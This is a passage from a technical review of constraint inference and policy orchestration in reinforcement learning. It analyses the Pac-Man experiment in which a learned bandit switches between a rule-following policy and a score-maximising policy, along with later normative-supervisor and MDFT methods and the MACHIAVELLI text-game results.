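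The danger comes from checking only the present state. Suppose the car with weak brakes drives at 20 m/s and brakes only when it reaches the edge of the stronger car's tube. It starts braking 25 m from the wall and hits it at about 12 m/s.

| Brakes of the demonstrator's car | Brakes of the new car | Distance the new car needs at 20 m/s | Distance at which it brakes if it plans ahead | Distance at which it brakes if it checks only the present state |
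|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 25 m | 40 m | 40 m |
| 8 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 40 m | 40 m | 25 m, and it crashes |

So a designer who wants to use an inferred set as the boundary for switching between policies should first recalculate it for the new agent, by treating the inferred set as the failure set and calculating the new agent's tube around it. This requires a model of the new agent's dynamics. If the inferred set contains all of F, the result is safe for any new agent, but too cautious for one more agile than the demonstrator.

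### Why earlier tests did not show the problem

Qadri and colleagues point out that researchers usually test constraint inference on agile systems. If an agent can stop or turn away almost instantly, its tube is hardly larger than F, so the inferred constraint looks like the rule itself. On a grid where the agent chooses a new direction at every step, only the forbidden cells are dangerous. Pac-Man is also agile because it can reverse at any moment and outrun scared ghosts. It is likely to be trapped into eating one only if ghosts close in from both sides.

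This may also explain why the position limit that Anwar and colleagues inferred from the ant robot still worked on other robots. A robot that moves slowly can stop close to such a limit.

A later transfer test also changed the dynamics only slightly. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared inferred costs with inferred penalties on four grids. Between learning and transfer, they raised the share of random moves from 5% to 10% and the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15. Agents with the transferred costs learned to obey the rule, while agents with the transferred penalties broke it. This result is a good reason to keep the constraint separate from the reward when the task will change, although doing so increases the bound on the number of samples by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ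 = 0.9. The test provides little evidence about agents with different bodies, because moving and stopping worked almost the same way before and after the transfer.

### Separating the rule from the demonstrator's dynamics

Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations under several dynamics, inferring a constraint for each, and forbidding only the states that all of the constraints forbid. Every tube contains F, so their intersection does too, but it excludes states from which only some of the agents are bound to fail.

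How well this works depends on which demonstrators are used. In the braking example, combining the two cars gives the tube of the car with better brakes, and adding ten cars with worse brakes would change nothing. Getting close to F requires either one extremely agile demonstrator or several that are agile in different ways, such as one that brakes hard and another that turns sharply.

Intersecting the constraints removes a false ban on any state that even one demonstrator visits, but it also removes a real ban if even one constraint omits the state. If each of five constraints independently has a 2% chance of omitting a forbidden state, the intersection omits it almost 10% of the time.

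The closest later test of this idea, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026), infers rewards rather than constraints. It builds on earlier proofs that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can be enough to identify a reward that transfers. Its algorithm first cycles through the available dynamics, then requests demonstrations under whichever are estimated to be most informative. It learned an equally transferable reward from as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that the comparison methods needed. This is encouraging, but the paper assumes that the reward is a bounded weighted sum of known features. A hard constraint acts like an infinite penalty, so the paper's guarantees don't cover it.

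The other proposal is to infer the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics. If distance to the wall is the only feature in the braking example, the constraint can't represent the tube, which also depends on speed. Drivers of both cars will sometimes creep to within a meter of the wall, so zero is the only distance that appears in neither set of recordings, and both sets give the same constraint.

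To use an inferred constraint on a different agent, someone must know which features the rule depends on. If the real rule were "drive slowly near the wall", a constraint learned without speed as a feature could not represent it. Qadri and colleagues add that the new agent must be able to match the demonstrator's behavior as measured by those features.

Some later results support this approach. In single-demonstration tests, Zhang and colleagues also inferred the radius of a round obstacle for two systems with momentum. They got exactly the true value of 8 for a quadcopter, and 0.22 instead of 0.20 for a swimming robot. The constraint depends only on position, and a separate learned model accounts for the dynamics, so the result describes the obstacle and not the tube. But they had to supply the obstacle's center and shape, and they didn't give the constraint to another agent.

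The maze experiments, where the constraint's form was unknown, can't show whether the network had learned the walls or the tube, because they scored the learned maps only at zero velocity. An agent at rest outside a wall isn't in the tube, so the walls and the tube cover the same positions at that speed. By the experiment's equations of motion, an agent driving straight at a wall at full speed needs about 0.09 units to stop, in a maze 2 units wide. A map drawn at full speed would show which one the network had learned.

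Two other methods transfer constraints to new situations. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* aims to transfer a constraint learned with one object to new objects with different dynamic properties. *ILCL* (2025), which learns rules about the order and timing of events, was tested by transferring its constraints to new, randomly generated environments. Every method compared in that test received features related to the true constraint, so the results don't show whether a learner could find such features by itself.

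A more direct test would be to train each of the two simulated cars on the constraint inferred from the other, counting collisions during and after training and measuring how much longer the routes become.

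## The Pac-Man experiment: two policies and a learned switch

Noothigattu and colleagues test whether an agent can combine a policy learned from demonstrations with one trained on the game score. The demonstrator and the learner control the same Pac-Man in the same maze, so constraints don't have to be transferred between different bodies. The conference version, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2019), reports the same results in fewer pages.

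### Demonstrations from a program

Noothigattu and colleagues generated the demonstrations with a program trained to maximize the game score minus 1,000 points for each ghost eaten, so eating a ghost was worth 200 − 1000 = −800 points. They then replaced 3% of the program's moves with random ones to imitate human error, and recorded 100 games. Dice's *How Pac-Man Might Make Artificial Intelligence Even Smarter* reported that IBM, where most of the group worked, used games played by people, but the paper describes only games played by the program.

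Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut works only in an experiment. Anyone who can write the penalty already knows the rule, so in a real application the demonstrations would have to come from people.

To infer a reward from the recordings, the experiment used a method that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. The method adjusts trial weights until a policy trained on them encounters each feature about as often as the demonstrator does. It produces several candidate sets of weights, and in Abbeel and Ng's version the designer picks one after looking at how each resulting policy behaves. This choice is easy in Pac-Man because the designer knows what good behavior looks like.

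The four features were the number of dots eaten in a step, whether the player won, the number of ghosts eaten, and whether the player lost. Apart from the one-point penalty for each step, these are the only events that change the game score. Because the experimenters supplied the number of ghosts eaten as a feature, the learner only had to find the sign and size of its weight.

The learned weights, in the order just given, were 2.84, 55.07, −970.59 and −234.34, each divided by 1,000. Noothigattu and colleagues rescaled them so that their absolute values add up to about 1,210, the total for the game's own weights. The last column of the table gives the result.

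| Event | Game score | Reward used to train the demonstrator | Inferred reward, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Winning | 500 | 500 | 53 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | −800 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −500 | −225 |

The method clearly learned the rule against eating ghosts. But it inferred a whole new reward instead of adding a constraint to the known one, and it got the rest of that reward wrong. In the game, a win is worth 50 dots and a loss is worth −50, but the inferred reward values them at 19 and −83. The method probably undervalued winning because a player can't win without eating all 97 dots, so the recordings contain little information about how to divide the credit between the dots and the win.

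A check on ordinary games shows the same weakness. Noothigattu and colleagues ran the method on 100 games by the reward policy, which eats ghosts freely, and got weights of 2.44, 138.80, 282.49 and −949.17. They describe these as almost equivalent to the true weights in terms of the best policy, which may be right, but the numbers are far off. Under the inferred weights, a ghost is worth 116 dots instead of 20, and twice as much as a win instead of two fifths as much. These errors matter because the orchestrator adds the inferred reward to the game's reward, so the result depends on the size of each. They might not matter if an agent followed only the inferred reward.

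Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object to the mixture on philosophical grounds. They argue that because the reward behind π_C blends points for playing well with a penalty meant to be moral, the experiment has no moral standard for judging the agent's behavior. (They quote the weight on winning as 0.5507, which is ten times the published figure.) A designer who only wants Pac-Man to leave ghosts alone may not care whether the behavior counts as moral, but the blend also has a practical effect. Raising the constraint weight λ lowers the reward for winning as well as changing the penalty for eating a ghost. At λ = 0.4, the combined reward for winning is 0.4 × 53 + 0.6 × 500 = 321, down from 500. Keeping the task reward fixed and learning only a penalty, as Glazier and colleagues did later, avoids this.

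### How well each policy plays

The program learns both policies with Q-learning. The maze has far too many states to store Q-values in a table, so the program estimates each one as a weighted sum of features of the state and the move. The features include whether the move eats a dot, whether Pac-Man could collide with a scared or unscared ghost, and the distances to the next dot and to the nearest ghost of each kind. The program updates the weights after each move.

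Over 100 games, the reward policy π_R averaged 1675.86 points. Its best game reached 2144, close to the ceiling of 2170. The constraint policy π_C averaged 1268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. The difference of about 407 points is roughly the value of two ghosts.

An agent that eats no ghosts can score at most 1370, and π_C alone came within about 100 points of that. Most of the shortfall probably comes from lost games. A loss lowers the score by at least 1,000 points compared with a perfect game, because the player misses the 500 points for winning and is docked another 500, so π_C can't have lost more than about ten of the hundred games.

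This limits what the experiment can show about the benefit of switching, because π_C had little room to improve. Noothigattu and colleagues plot the combined agent's score as a curve but don't compare it to the demonstrator's. The paper therefore doesn't establish that mixing the policies produces higher scores than the recorded games, which was one of the arguments for keeping two policies.

### Contextual bandits and Thompson sampling

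The orchestrator learns which policy to use in each situation by trying them. Noothigattu and colleagues treat this choice as a *contextual bandit* problem.

A *multi-armed bandit* problem is named after slot machines. A player faces several machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts, and each round pulls one and sees only what it pays. Always pulling the arm that has paid best so far risks missing a better one, but constantly trying the others wastes rounds. In the contextual version, the player also sees some features of the situation before each choice, and the best arm may depend on them. Choosing which advertisement to show each visitor to a website is an example.

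*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, handles the trade-off through random draws. The player keeps an estimate of each arm's payout and of its uncertainty. On each round, the player randomly draws one plausible value for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Suppose two arms have estimated payouts of 50 and 45, each with a standard deviation of 10. The second arm will have the higher draw on 36% of rounds, so the player keeps testing it. Once more data have cut both standard deviations to 2, that share falls to 4%.

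Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, gave the first guarantee for this method with contexts. They measure *regret*, the difference between the expected payout of the best arm and that of the chosen arm, added up over all rounds. With d features and T rounds, they prove that total regret is very likely to stay below a bound that grows roughly as

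d^(3/2) × √T

ignoring logarithmic factors. Since the bound grows more slowly than T, the bound on average regret per round shrinks toward zero, and four times as many rounds roughly halve it. The proof doesn't require the payouts to follow any particular bell curve, and it holds even if an adversary picks each context after seeing the earlier choices. It does require the expected payout to be a linear function of the features.

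This kind of regret compares the arms only in the situations that came up. A player who walks into a dead end and then chooses the best moves available there has no further regret, even though the earlier step was a mistake. This matters little for advertisements, but in Pac-Man each move determines which situations come next, so Noothigattu and colleagues had to change the method.

### The orchestrator, line by line

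The two arms of the bandit are π_C and π_R, which have finished training by this point and no longer change. The context has two entries, the number 1 and the distance from Pac-Man to the nearest scared ghost. For each policy, the orchestrator learns two weights, one for each entry. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. For each policy, set the estimated weights μ̂ and a running total f to zero, and set a matrix B to the identity matrix. B keeps track of which contexts the policy has faced, and f of how well it did in them.
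2. Observe the first state.
3. Repeat the remaining lines at every step of training.
4. For each policy, draw random weights from a normal distribution centered on μ̂. The more data B contains, the narrower the distribution.
5. Multiply each policy's drawn weights by the context, and pick the policy with the higher result.
6. Make the move that this policy recommends.
7. Observe the new state s′, the game reward r_R, and the reward r_C that the inferred weights assign to the move.
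8. Calculate a training signal from these.
9. Update B and f for the chosen policy, and recalculate its μ̂ as the weights that best fit its signals so far.

Line 8 contains the main change to the original method. The signal is

λ (r_C + γ V_C(s′)) + (1 − λ) (r_R + γ V_R(s′))

V_C(s′) is the inferred reward that π_C could collect from the new state onward, and V_R(s′) is the game reward that π_R could collect from there. With these terms, the signal depends on where a move leads as well as on its immediate reward. Both are defined as if a single policy played the rest of the game, although the orchestrator can switch again at the next step.

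A reward plus the discounted value of the next state is, on average, the Q-value of the move just made. So the orchestrator is in effect estimating λQ_C + (1 − λ)Q_R for each policy's recommendation. If a_C is the move that π_C recommends and a_R the one that π_R recommends, then π_C is the better choice when

λ [Q_C(s, a_C) − Q_C(s, a_R)] > (1 − λ) [Q_R(s, a_R) − Q_R(s, a_C)]

The first bracket is how much inferred reward the agent would lose by following π_R. The second is how many game points it would lose by following π_C. At λ = 0 only game points count, so the agent always follows π_R, while at λ = 1 only the inferred reward counts, so it always follows π_C. Where the two policies give the same move, both brackets are zero and the choice of policy makes no difference.

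With such a small context, the orchestrator can learn only simple rules. Each policy's predicted signal is a constant plus a slope times the distance, which is a straight line. The orchestrator ends up preferring whichever line is higher at the current distance. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so it can learn to use one policy throughout, or one policy below a certain distance and the other above it, but nothing more complicated. (The distance needs some value when no ghost is scared, and the paper doesn't specify one.)

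The true signal isn't a linear function of the context, because it also depends on how many dots remain and where the unscared ghosts are, which the context omits. Agrawal and Goyal's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the orchestrator, and the evidence that the orchestrator works comes from the experiment.

### A sudden change at λ ≈ 0.22

Noothigattu and colleagues trained the orchestrator for 100 games at each of a range of λ values, then tested it on another 100. The agent ate many ghosts at values up to 0.215 and almost none from 0.22 upward. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), a later study of the same game, reports about two ghosts per game at low weights and one at high weights. The one-ghost figure conflicts with the original report and is probably a mistake.

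The paper doesn't explain why the change comes where it does, but a one-step calculation gets fairly close. Suppose a scared ghost is next to Pac-Man, and ignore everything except the ghost. Eating it gains 200 in the game reward and loses 930 in the inferred reward. The two balance when

(1 − λ) × 200 = λ × 930, so λ = 200 / 1130 ≈ 0.177

The observed change comes at a higher weight, as if eating a ghost were worth about 255 to 262 points to the agent instead of 200. The difference must come from terms the calculation leaves out, including the values of the next state, errors in the estimated Q-values, and the averaging over all situations that share the same distance. Adding the dot that Pac-Man could eat instead of the ghost doesn't explain the difference, because it lowers the balance point slightly, to 0.169.

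The change is probably so abrupt because eating any ghost earns the same reward. A weight that makes one ghost not worth eating therefore does the same for nearly all of them. If the reward for eating ghosts were larger, the change would happen at a different weight.

The balance point also depends on the rescaling. The inferred weights originally had a total of about 1.26, with −0.97 for eating a ghost. If Noothigattu and colleagues had used those weights, the same calculation would have put the balance point at 200 / 200.97, or about 0.995. An agent with λ = 0.9 would still have eaten ghosts, even though 0.9 seems to give the rule a heavy weight. A constraint weight therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of both rewards.

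In practice a user would have to find the jump by trying different weights and counting violations, which in Pac-Man means counting the ghosts eaten. Violations are harder to count when the user relies on demonstrations because the rule is hard to state, so it would be harder to tell which side of the jump the agent was on. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest learning λ from the demonstrations too, but leave this for future work.

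### The switching pattern

For moderate weights above the jump, the orchestrator learned to use π_C whenever at least one ghost was scared and π_R the rest of the time. A game therefore starts with π_R, switches to π_C when Pac-Man eats a capsule, and returns to π_R when the ghosts recover. Noothigattu and colleagues made a video of an agent trained at λ = 0.4 playing this way.

Nobody programmed this pattern, but it makes sense. The paper explains that the agent can't break the rule when no ghost is scared, so it may as well go for points. When a ghost is scared, it is better to be safe.

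This is nearly true, but Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found an exception in the same game. Pac-Man can reach a capsule at the same moment as a ghost. The ghost isn't scared before the move, so nothing in the state marks the move as a violation, but Pac-Man eats the capsule and then the ghost in a single step. Under the learned pattern, π_R would be in control of this move. Giving the constraint more weight wouldn't help much, because the context is the same as in any other state without a scared ghost.

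The orchestrator also can't be safer than π_C, which ate three ghosts in 100 games. Neufeld and colleagues note that any agent can be trapped between two scared ghosts and then has to eat one of them.

### How transparent the agent is

Noothigattu and colleagues say they combined two policies for transparency, rather than combining the two rewards, or two sets of recordings, and training a single policy. They add that an interpretable orchestrator like theirs also lets people see why it chose one policy over the other.

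The claim holds up well for the switch itself, because the orchestrator consists of two straight lines that anyone can plot to see where they cross. But this is due as much to the tiny context as to the design. With thirty features, each policy would have thirty-one weights, and the reason for a particular switch would be much harder to work out.

Seeing which policy is in control also gives an observer limited information about why the agent made a move. When both policies recommend the same move, the label gives the observer no information about the rule, and the paper doesn't report how often the policies disagree. When they do disagree, the observer can see that a move to the left came from π_C, but not whether its purpose was to avoid a ghost, reach a dot or flee a different ghost. Neufeld and colleagues similarly argue that the ethical reasoning remains partly implicit, that the agent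 doesn't justify its choices, and that it isn't clear whether the method would stay transparent with a more complicated set of rules.

A designer could do better without changing the agent much. The Q-values in this experiment are weighted sums of a few readable features, so the designer could list how much each feature contributed to any move's value. A log might record that π_C turned left mainly because a collision with a scared ghost was possible on the right. This wouldn't work as well for a policy stored in a neural network.

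Another approach splits the reward instead of the features. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) does this with Pac-Man agents whose reward has four components: ordinary dots, capsules, scared ghosts and dying. The agent estimates a separate Q-value for each component, and an observer can compare these values to see which kind of reward a move is aimed at. The reward weights alone can be misleading. Ordinary dots earned the least per item, at 1 point compared with 20 or more for a ghost, yet an agent with no special preference for any component concentrated very strongly on dots.

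The same study chooses which states to show people by finding those where the best move is much better than the second best. For the orchestrated agent, a natural choice would be states where π_C and π_R disagree and the disagreement has serious consequences. A person could check a few dozen of these, which would be more useful than watching a colored label change during a hundred games.

### Later experiments in the same maze

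The best-known follow-ups keep the maze and the rule but replace the demonstrations and the orchestrator. Neufeld and colleagues wrote the rule in a formal logic of obligations and had a program called a normative supervisor check every move. Before the trained policy chooses, the supervisor removes any move that could bring Pac-Man into contact with a scared ghost. If no permitted move is left, it selects the moves that break the fewest norms. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* does the same with a different, faster logic program.

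| Agent | Test games | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_R of Noothigattu and colleagues | 100 | 1675.9 | about 2 |
| π_C of Noothigattu and colleagues | 100 | 1268.5 | 0.03 |
| Neufeld and colleagues, trained on the score | 100 | 1503.5 | 1.70 |
| Neufeld and colleagues, trained to treat all ghosts alike | 100 | 1189.4 | 0.05 |
| Neufeld and colleagues, trained on the score, with supervisor | 100 | 1211.7 | 0 |
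| *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, with supervisor | 1,000 | 1217 | 0.031 |

The figure of about two ghosts for π_R comes from the later study's description of the orchestrated agent at low constraint weights, where nearly all actions come from π_R.

The fourth row poses the biggest problem for the original experiment. Neufeld and colleagues trained this agent with features that don't distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones, so it learned to avoid both. It had no demonstrations and no rule, yet it ate only five ghosts in 100 games, compared with three for π_C. A low ghost count in this maze is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned the rule. The inferred weights are better evidence. So is π_C's score, which was 79 points higher per game, although different groups trained the two agents.

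The counts are also too small to rank the agents. Three ghosts in 100 games are compatible with a long-run average between about 0.006 and 0.09 per game. The supervisor's perfect record may also be partly luck, since *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* lists 0.043 ghosts per game for the same supervisor. Neufeld and colleagues compare their results with the original figures for π_R and π_C, each playing alone, and not those for the orchestrated agent.

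The supervisors do have an advantage when the rule changes. For a "vegetarian" Pac-Man, who may eat the orange ghost but not the blue one, Neufeld and colleagues edited the written rule and reused the trained policy. The agent won 94% of its games, scored 1413.8 on average, and ate 0.01 blue ghosts and 0.79 orange ones per game. They then used the log of violations to find four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply, and added a rule to avoid them. In the next 100 games the agent ate no blue ghosts, but its average score fell to 1336.2.

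The original design would need changes to learn this rule. Its features count ghosts without regard to color, so demonstrations of vegetarian play would produce a single weight for all ghosts. The method might well succeed with a separate feature for each color and a context that distinguishes the two ghosts, but someone would have to know that color mattered to make those changes.

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* includes a still harder rule. Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless he has already eaten a ghost, and must stand still for one move after eating any ghost. The supervised agent ate 0.002 blue ghosts and 0.043 orange ghosts per game and won 89.9% of its games. To follow this rule, an orchestrator would need information about earlier events in the game and a policy that had learned to stop after a violation. Demonstrators who almost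 never eat a ghost provide hardly any examples of what to do afterward.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) returns to building compliance in during training. It replaces the ban on eating ghosts with a broader norm of "benevolence", which implies the ban. It then uses reinforcement learning with two objectives to produce a single policy that scores points and complies with the norm. The resulting behavior was the same as under the simple ban.

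No published replication of the learned switch itself seems to exist. The original papers don't report how much results varied between training runs, so it isn't known how reliably the orchestrator learns the same pattern, or how much the jump at 0.22 would move with a new set of demonstrations. Noothigattu and colleagues also didn't try a second rule, a second maze or a larger context.

The experiment's largest omission is that it had no human demonstrators. The demonstrations came from a program that made a random move 3% of the time, regardless of the situation. Human players err more when they are hurried, and they may disagree about whether a ghost that blunders into Pac-Man counts as eaten. Noothigattu and colleagues expected real demonstrators to follow different versions of a rule and proposed grouping the recordings by person. Glazier and colleagues, who built a different kind of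 orchestrator in 2021, also planned experiments with human decision makers and with learned orchestrators. A simple first test for Pac-Man would be to ask twenty people to play without eating ghosts, infer the weights from each person's games, and see whether the jump stays in the same place.

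## Choosing how to combine the two policies

Noothigattu and colleagues train two separate policies for their Pac-Man agent, one for the rule and one for the score, and then combine them with a learned switch. A designer could also combine the rule and the score earlier, or replace the switch with an average, a model of human attention or a written rule.

### Data, reward or policy

Noothigattu and colleagues describe two earlier stages at which a designer can combine the demonstrations with the game reward. The designer can combine them in the *data* by training π_R, recording it playing many games, and pooling these recordings with the demonstrators' games. Inverse reinforcement learning is then used to infer one reward from the pool, and one policy is trained on that reward. The designer can instead combine them in the *reward* by inferring a reward from the demonstrations alone, adding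 it to the game reward with weights λ and 1 − λ, and training one policy on the sum.

Combining the policies in the data, by pooling the recordings and inferring one reward from them, seems the worst choice. The designer knows the game reward exactly, but this method discards it and tries to recover it from recordings. Noothigattu and colleagues got inaccurate weights this way even when they used only ordinary games. The pooled recordings also conflict, because players eat about two ghosts in some games and almost none in the others. A reward with a single weight for ghosts can't reproduce both, since it can only make ghosts worth eating, not worth eating, or exactly neutral.

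Training one policy on the combined reward should, in theory, give the best performance. Any pattern of switching between π_C and π_R is itself a policy, so no switch can beat the best policy for the combined reward, as measured by that reward. At λ = 0.4, eating a ghost is worth 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 930 = −252 points, so a policy trained on the combined reward can plan the whole game around leaving ghosts alone. A switching agent can't, since π_R learned to value capsules partly because they let it eat ghosts for 200 points each, so it may go out of its way to reach a capsule, only for π_C to take over and leave the ghosts alone.

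Noothigattu and colleagues don't compare the three stages experimentally, so nobody knows how much performance their design gives up. Combining at the policy stage provides the transparency they wanted, and it also takes less training to change the weight. If the rewards are combined instead, each new λ requires training a new policy, whereas the Pac-Man orchestrator has only four weights to relearn.

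Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, formally define a moral value, then design a training environment in which the agent learns to respect it while pursuing its own objective. This approach suits a value that someone can already define. For a single rule with a fixed weight, training on a combined reward seems the better default. Separate policies make more sense when the weight will change or when someone needs to monitor the switch between policies.

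### The forerunner: recommending films

The Pac-Man orchestrator developed from a simpler system that weighs individual actions instead of policies. In *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) imagine parents who don't want a film service to recommend certain films to their children, even ones the children would rate highly. A short demonstration paper, *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation* (2018), presents the same application.

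The system learns in two phases. In the first, it proposes recommendations and a teacher answers whether each is allowed. In the second, the teacher is gone and the system sees only ratings. It scores each option as

σ × predicted rating + (1 − σ) × predicted permission

and picks the highest. The user sets σ, which plays the role of 1 − λ in Pac-Man. Because one recommendation doesn't affect which options come next, the system needs no estimate of future value.

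Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this on real film ratings but assigned the users' ages at random and wrote the rules about age and genre themselves. The table shows the results after 100,000 randomly chosen teaching examples. Regret is the average shortfall from the best possible rating, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Weight on ratings (σ) | Average regret | Forbidden choices out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
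| 0 | 0.277 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.222 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 212 |
| 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,417 |
| 1 | about 0.18 | 27,654 |

An agent that was given the rules had a regret of 0.229. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that the learner did better at σ = 0.25, but the gap is too small to mean much. The agent with the rules didn't use the teaching examples, yet its regret varied between 0.215 and 0.229 from one set of runs to another.

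Violations increase over a range of weights here, whereas in Pac-Man they jump at a single weight. This is probably because forbidden films differ in how much extra rating they offer, while every ghost is worth 200 points.

The choice of teaching examples also mattered. At σ = 0.25, the system made 542 forbidden choices when Thompson sampling selected the examples and none when they were selected at random. Thompson sampling soon stops proposing what the teacher rejects, so it probably collected too few examples of forbidden choices. Recordings of a well-behaved demonstrator also contain too few of these examples.

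The second test concerned doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Balakrishnan and colleagues invented a rule against prescribing it to patients with two particular features. At σ = 0.25, the system broke the rule about 75 times per 1,000 decisions. A hospital shouldn't accept that rate, though a film service might.

### Greedy, averaged and attention-based mixing

Glazier and colleagues compare three ways to combine the two policies when choosing an action. All three use the policies' Q-values, and two convert these into probabilities that favor higher-valued actions.

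The *greedy* rule takes the action with the highest Q-value under either policy. Taken literally, it ignores the constraint. The constrained reward is the nominal reward minus a non-negative penalty, so the constraint can never raise an action's Q-value, and the highest value always comes from π_R. Comparing action probabilities instead would avoid this, and the agent would follow whichever policy favored a single action more strongly.

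The *weighted average* multiplies each policy's probabilities by a weight, adds them, and draws an action at random from the result. This is the same as tossing a weighted coin at every step to decide which policy acts. Like the bandit orchestrator, it switches between the policies, but without using the context.

Choosing between the two policies at random at each step can't enforce a hard constraint. If π_R takes a forbidden action 90% of the time, π_C never does, and the agent follows π_C with probability 0.9, the agent still takes the action 9% of the time. Over ten such opportunities, it has a 61% chance of breaking the rule at least once.

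The third method is *multi-alternative decision field theory* (MDFT), a psychological model of how people choose. In this model, attention moves between the task and the constraint until one action wins:

1. Pick the task or the constraint at random, using the weights as probabilities.
2. Give each action a score equal to its probability under the corresponding policy minus the average probability of the other actions.
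3. Shrink each action's running total a little, adjust it for competition from similar actions, and add the new score.
4. Repeat until a total reaches a threshold or the steps run out, then take the action with the highest total.

Glazier and colleagues use a three-action example to argue that this model can produce choices that a weighted average can't.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
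| Probability under π_R | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Probability under π_C | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Action 2 is a compromise, and psychologists have found that people tend to choose compromises more often than either extreme. If w is the weight on π_R, the weighted average gives the three actions these probabilities:

1/2 − w/3, 1/3, and 1/6 + w/3

The probabilities of the first and last actions always add up to 2/3, so at least one of them is 1/3 or more. The middle action's probability is always 1/3, so no weight can make it the most likely. At best, with w = 1/2, all three actions are tied.

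Glazier and colleagues write that MDFT can favor the middle action, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, but the formula in their paper doesn't give this result. The three actions score −1/4, 0 and 1/4 when attention is on the task, and 1/4, 0 and −1/4 when it is on the constraint. The middle action's total therefore stays at zero, while the totals of the two extremes are equal and opposite, so one of them is always ahead. The usual version of the theory adds random noise to the scores, which this formula omits. With noise, the middle action can win most often. It competes with both extremes, so the extremes' totals tend to rise and fall together. The middle action wins when both fall, and the extremes split the wins when both rise.

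Their theorem states that MDFT can produce some choice patterns that a weighted average can't. This is still true, but for a simpler reason. When all the attention is on the task, MDFT always takes action 3, while a weighted average takes it at most half the time.

The main practical difference is probably that MDFT chooses more decisively than a weighted average. Suppose three actions have probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 under π_R and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under π_C. With equal weights, the average selects the middle action 40% of the time. In MDFT, that action gains 0.1 at every step, while each of the others loses 0.05 on average. If totals shrink by a tenth per step and we ignore competition between similar actions, MDFT selects the middle action well over 90% of the time.

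### The test on 100 grids

Glazier and colleagues then compared the methods on 100 random grids where one action in ten fails. On each grid, a program that knew the constraints and acted optimally produced 200 demonstrations, from which their inference method estimated the penalties. They then ran each way of mixing the policies 200 times at each of 11 weightings, ranging from all weight on the constraints to all weight on the task.

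MDFT reached the goal in fewer steps than the weighted average at every weighting. It also broke fewer constraints and incurred smaller penalties. Its behavior was closer to the demonstrator's, especially when the constraint had a large weight. Glazier and colleagues suggest this is because most steps of the deliberation then consider only the constraint, whereas averaging weakens its influence.

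Much of MDFT's advantage could instead come from the randomness of the weighted average. MDFT found shorter routes even at the two extreme weightings, where only one policy counts and there is nothing to trade off. In those cases MDFT always takes that policy's best action, while the weighted average draws actions at random and sometimes takes a poor one. A fairer comparison would have the weighted average always take its most probable action.

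The experiment also doesn't test whether the trade-offs are human-like, because no people took part. A follow-up, *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022), uses MDFT itself to generate its "human-like" trajectories, so it can't test this either.

Even if the model matched people, the agent's purpose would determine whether it should copy them. Glazier and colleagues partly have decision support in mind, where a program predicts what a person will do and warns them of a likely mistake. Such a program needs to reproduce human errors, but an agent that acts by itself doesn't. People speed on the way to a hospital, but also when they are late for lunch, and a model fitted to their driving would learn both. It seems better to use human behavior to estimate how serious a violation is and have the agent apply that estimate consistently.

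### Mixing at run time in text games

A more recent study uses the weighted average on a much larger scale. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, worked with MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text-based games in which the player picks from a list of actions and many of the profitable ones are unethical. They trained an agent for points on each of ten games. Separately, they trained classifiers on other games to recognize types of violation such as killing or deception, with an average accuracy of 89%. At run time, the agent draws its action from

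(1 − α) × the game policy's probabilities + α × the classifier's probabilities

A new rule therefore needs a new classifier but no retraining of the agent.

The table gives points as a percentage of those available and violations on a scale where a random player scores 100. Each mixed agent targeted one type of violation. The killing and deception columns show the agents that targeted those types, and the total is an average over all the targeted agents. The last row shows an earlier agent, built by the benchmark's creators, that was penalized for harmful actions during training.

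| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Classifier alone, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |

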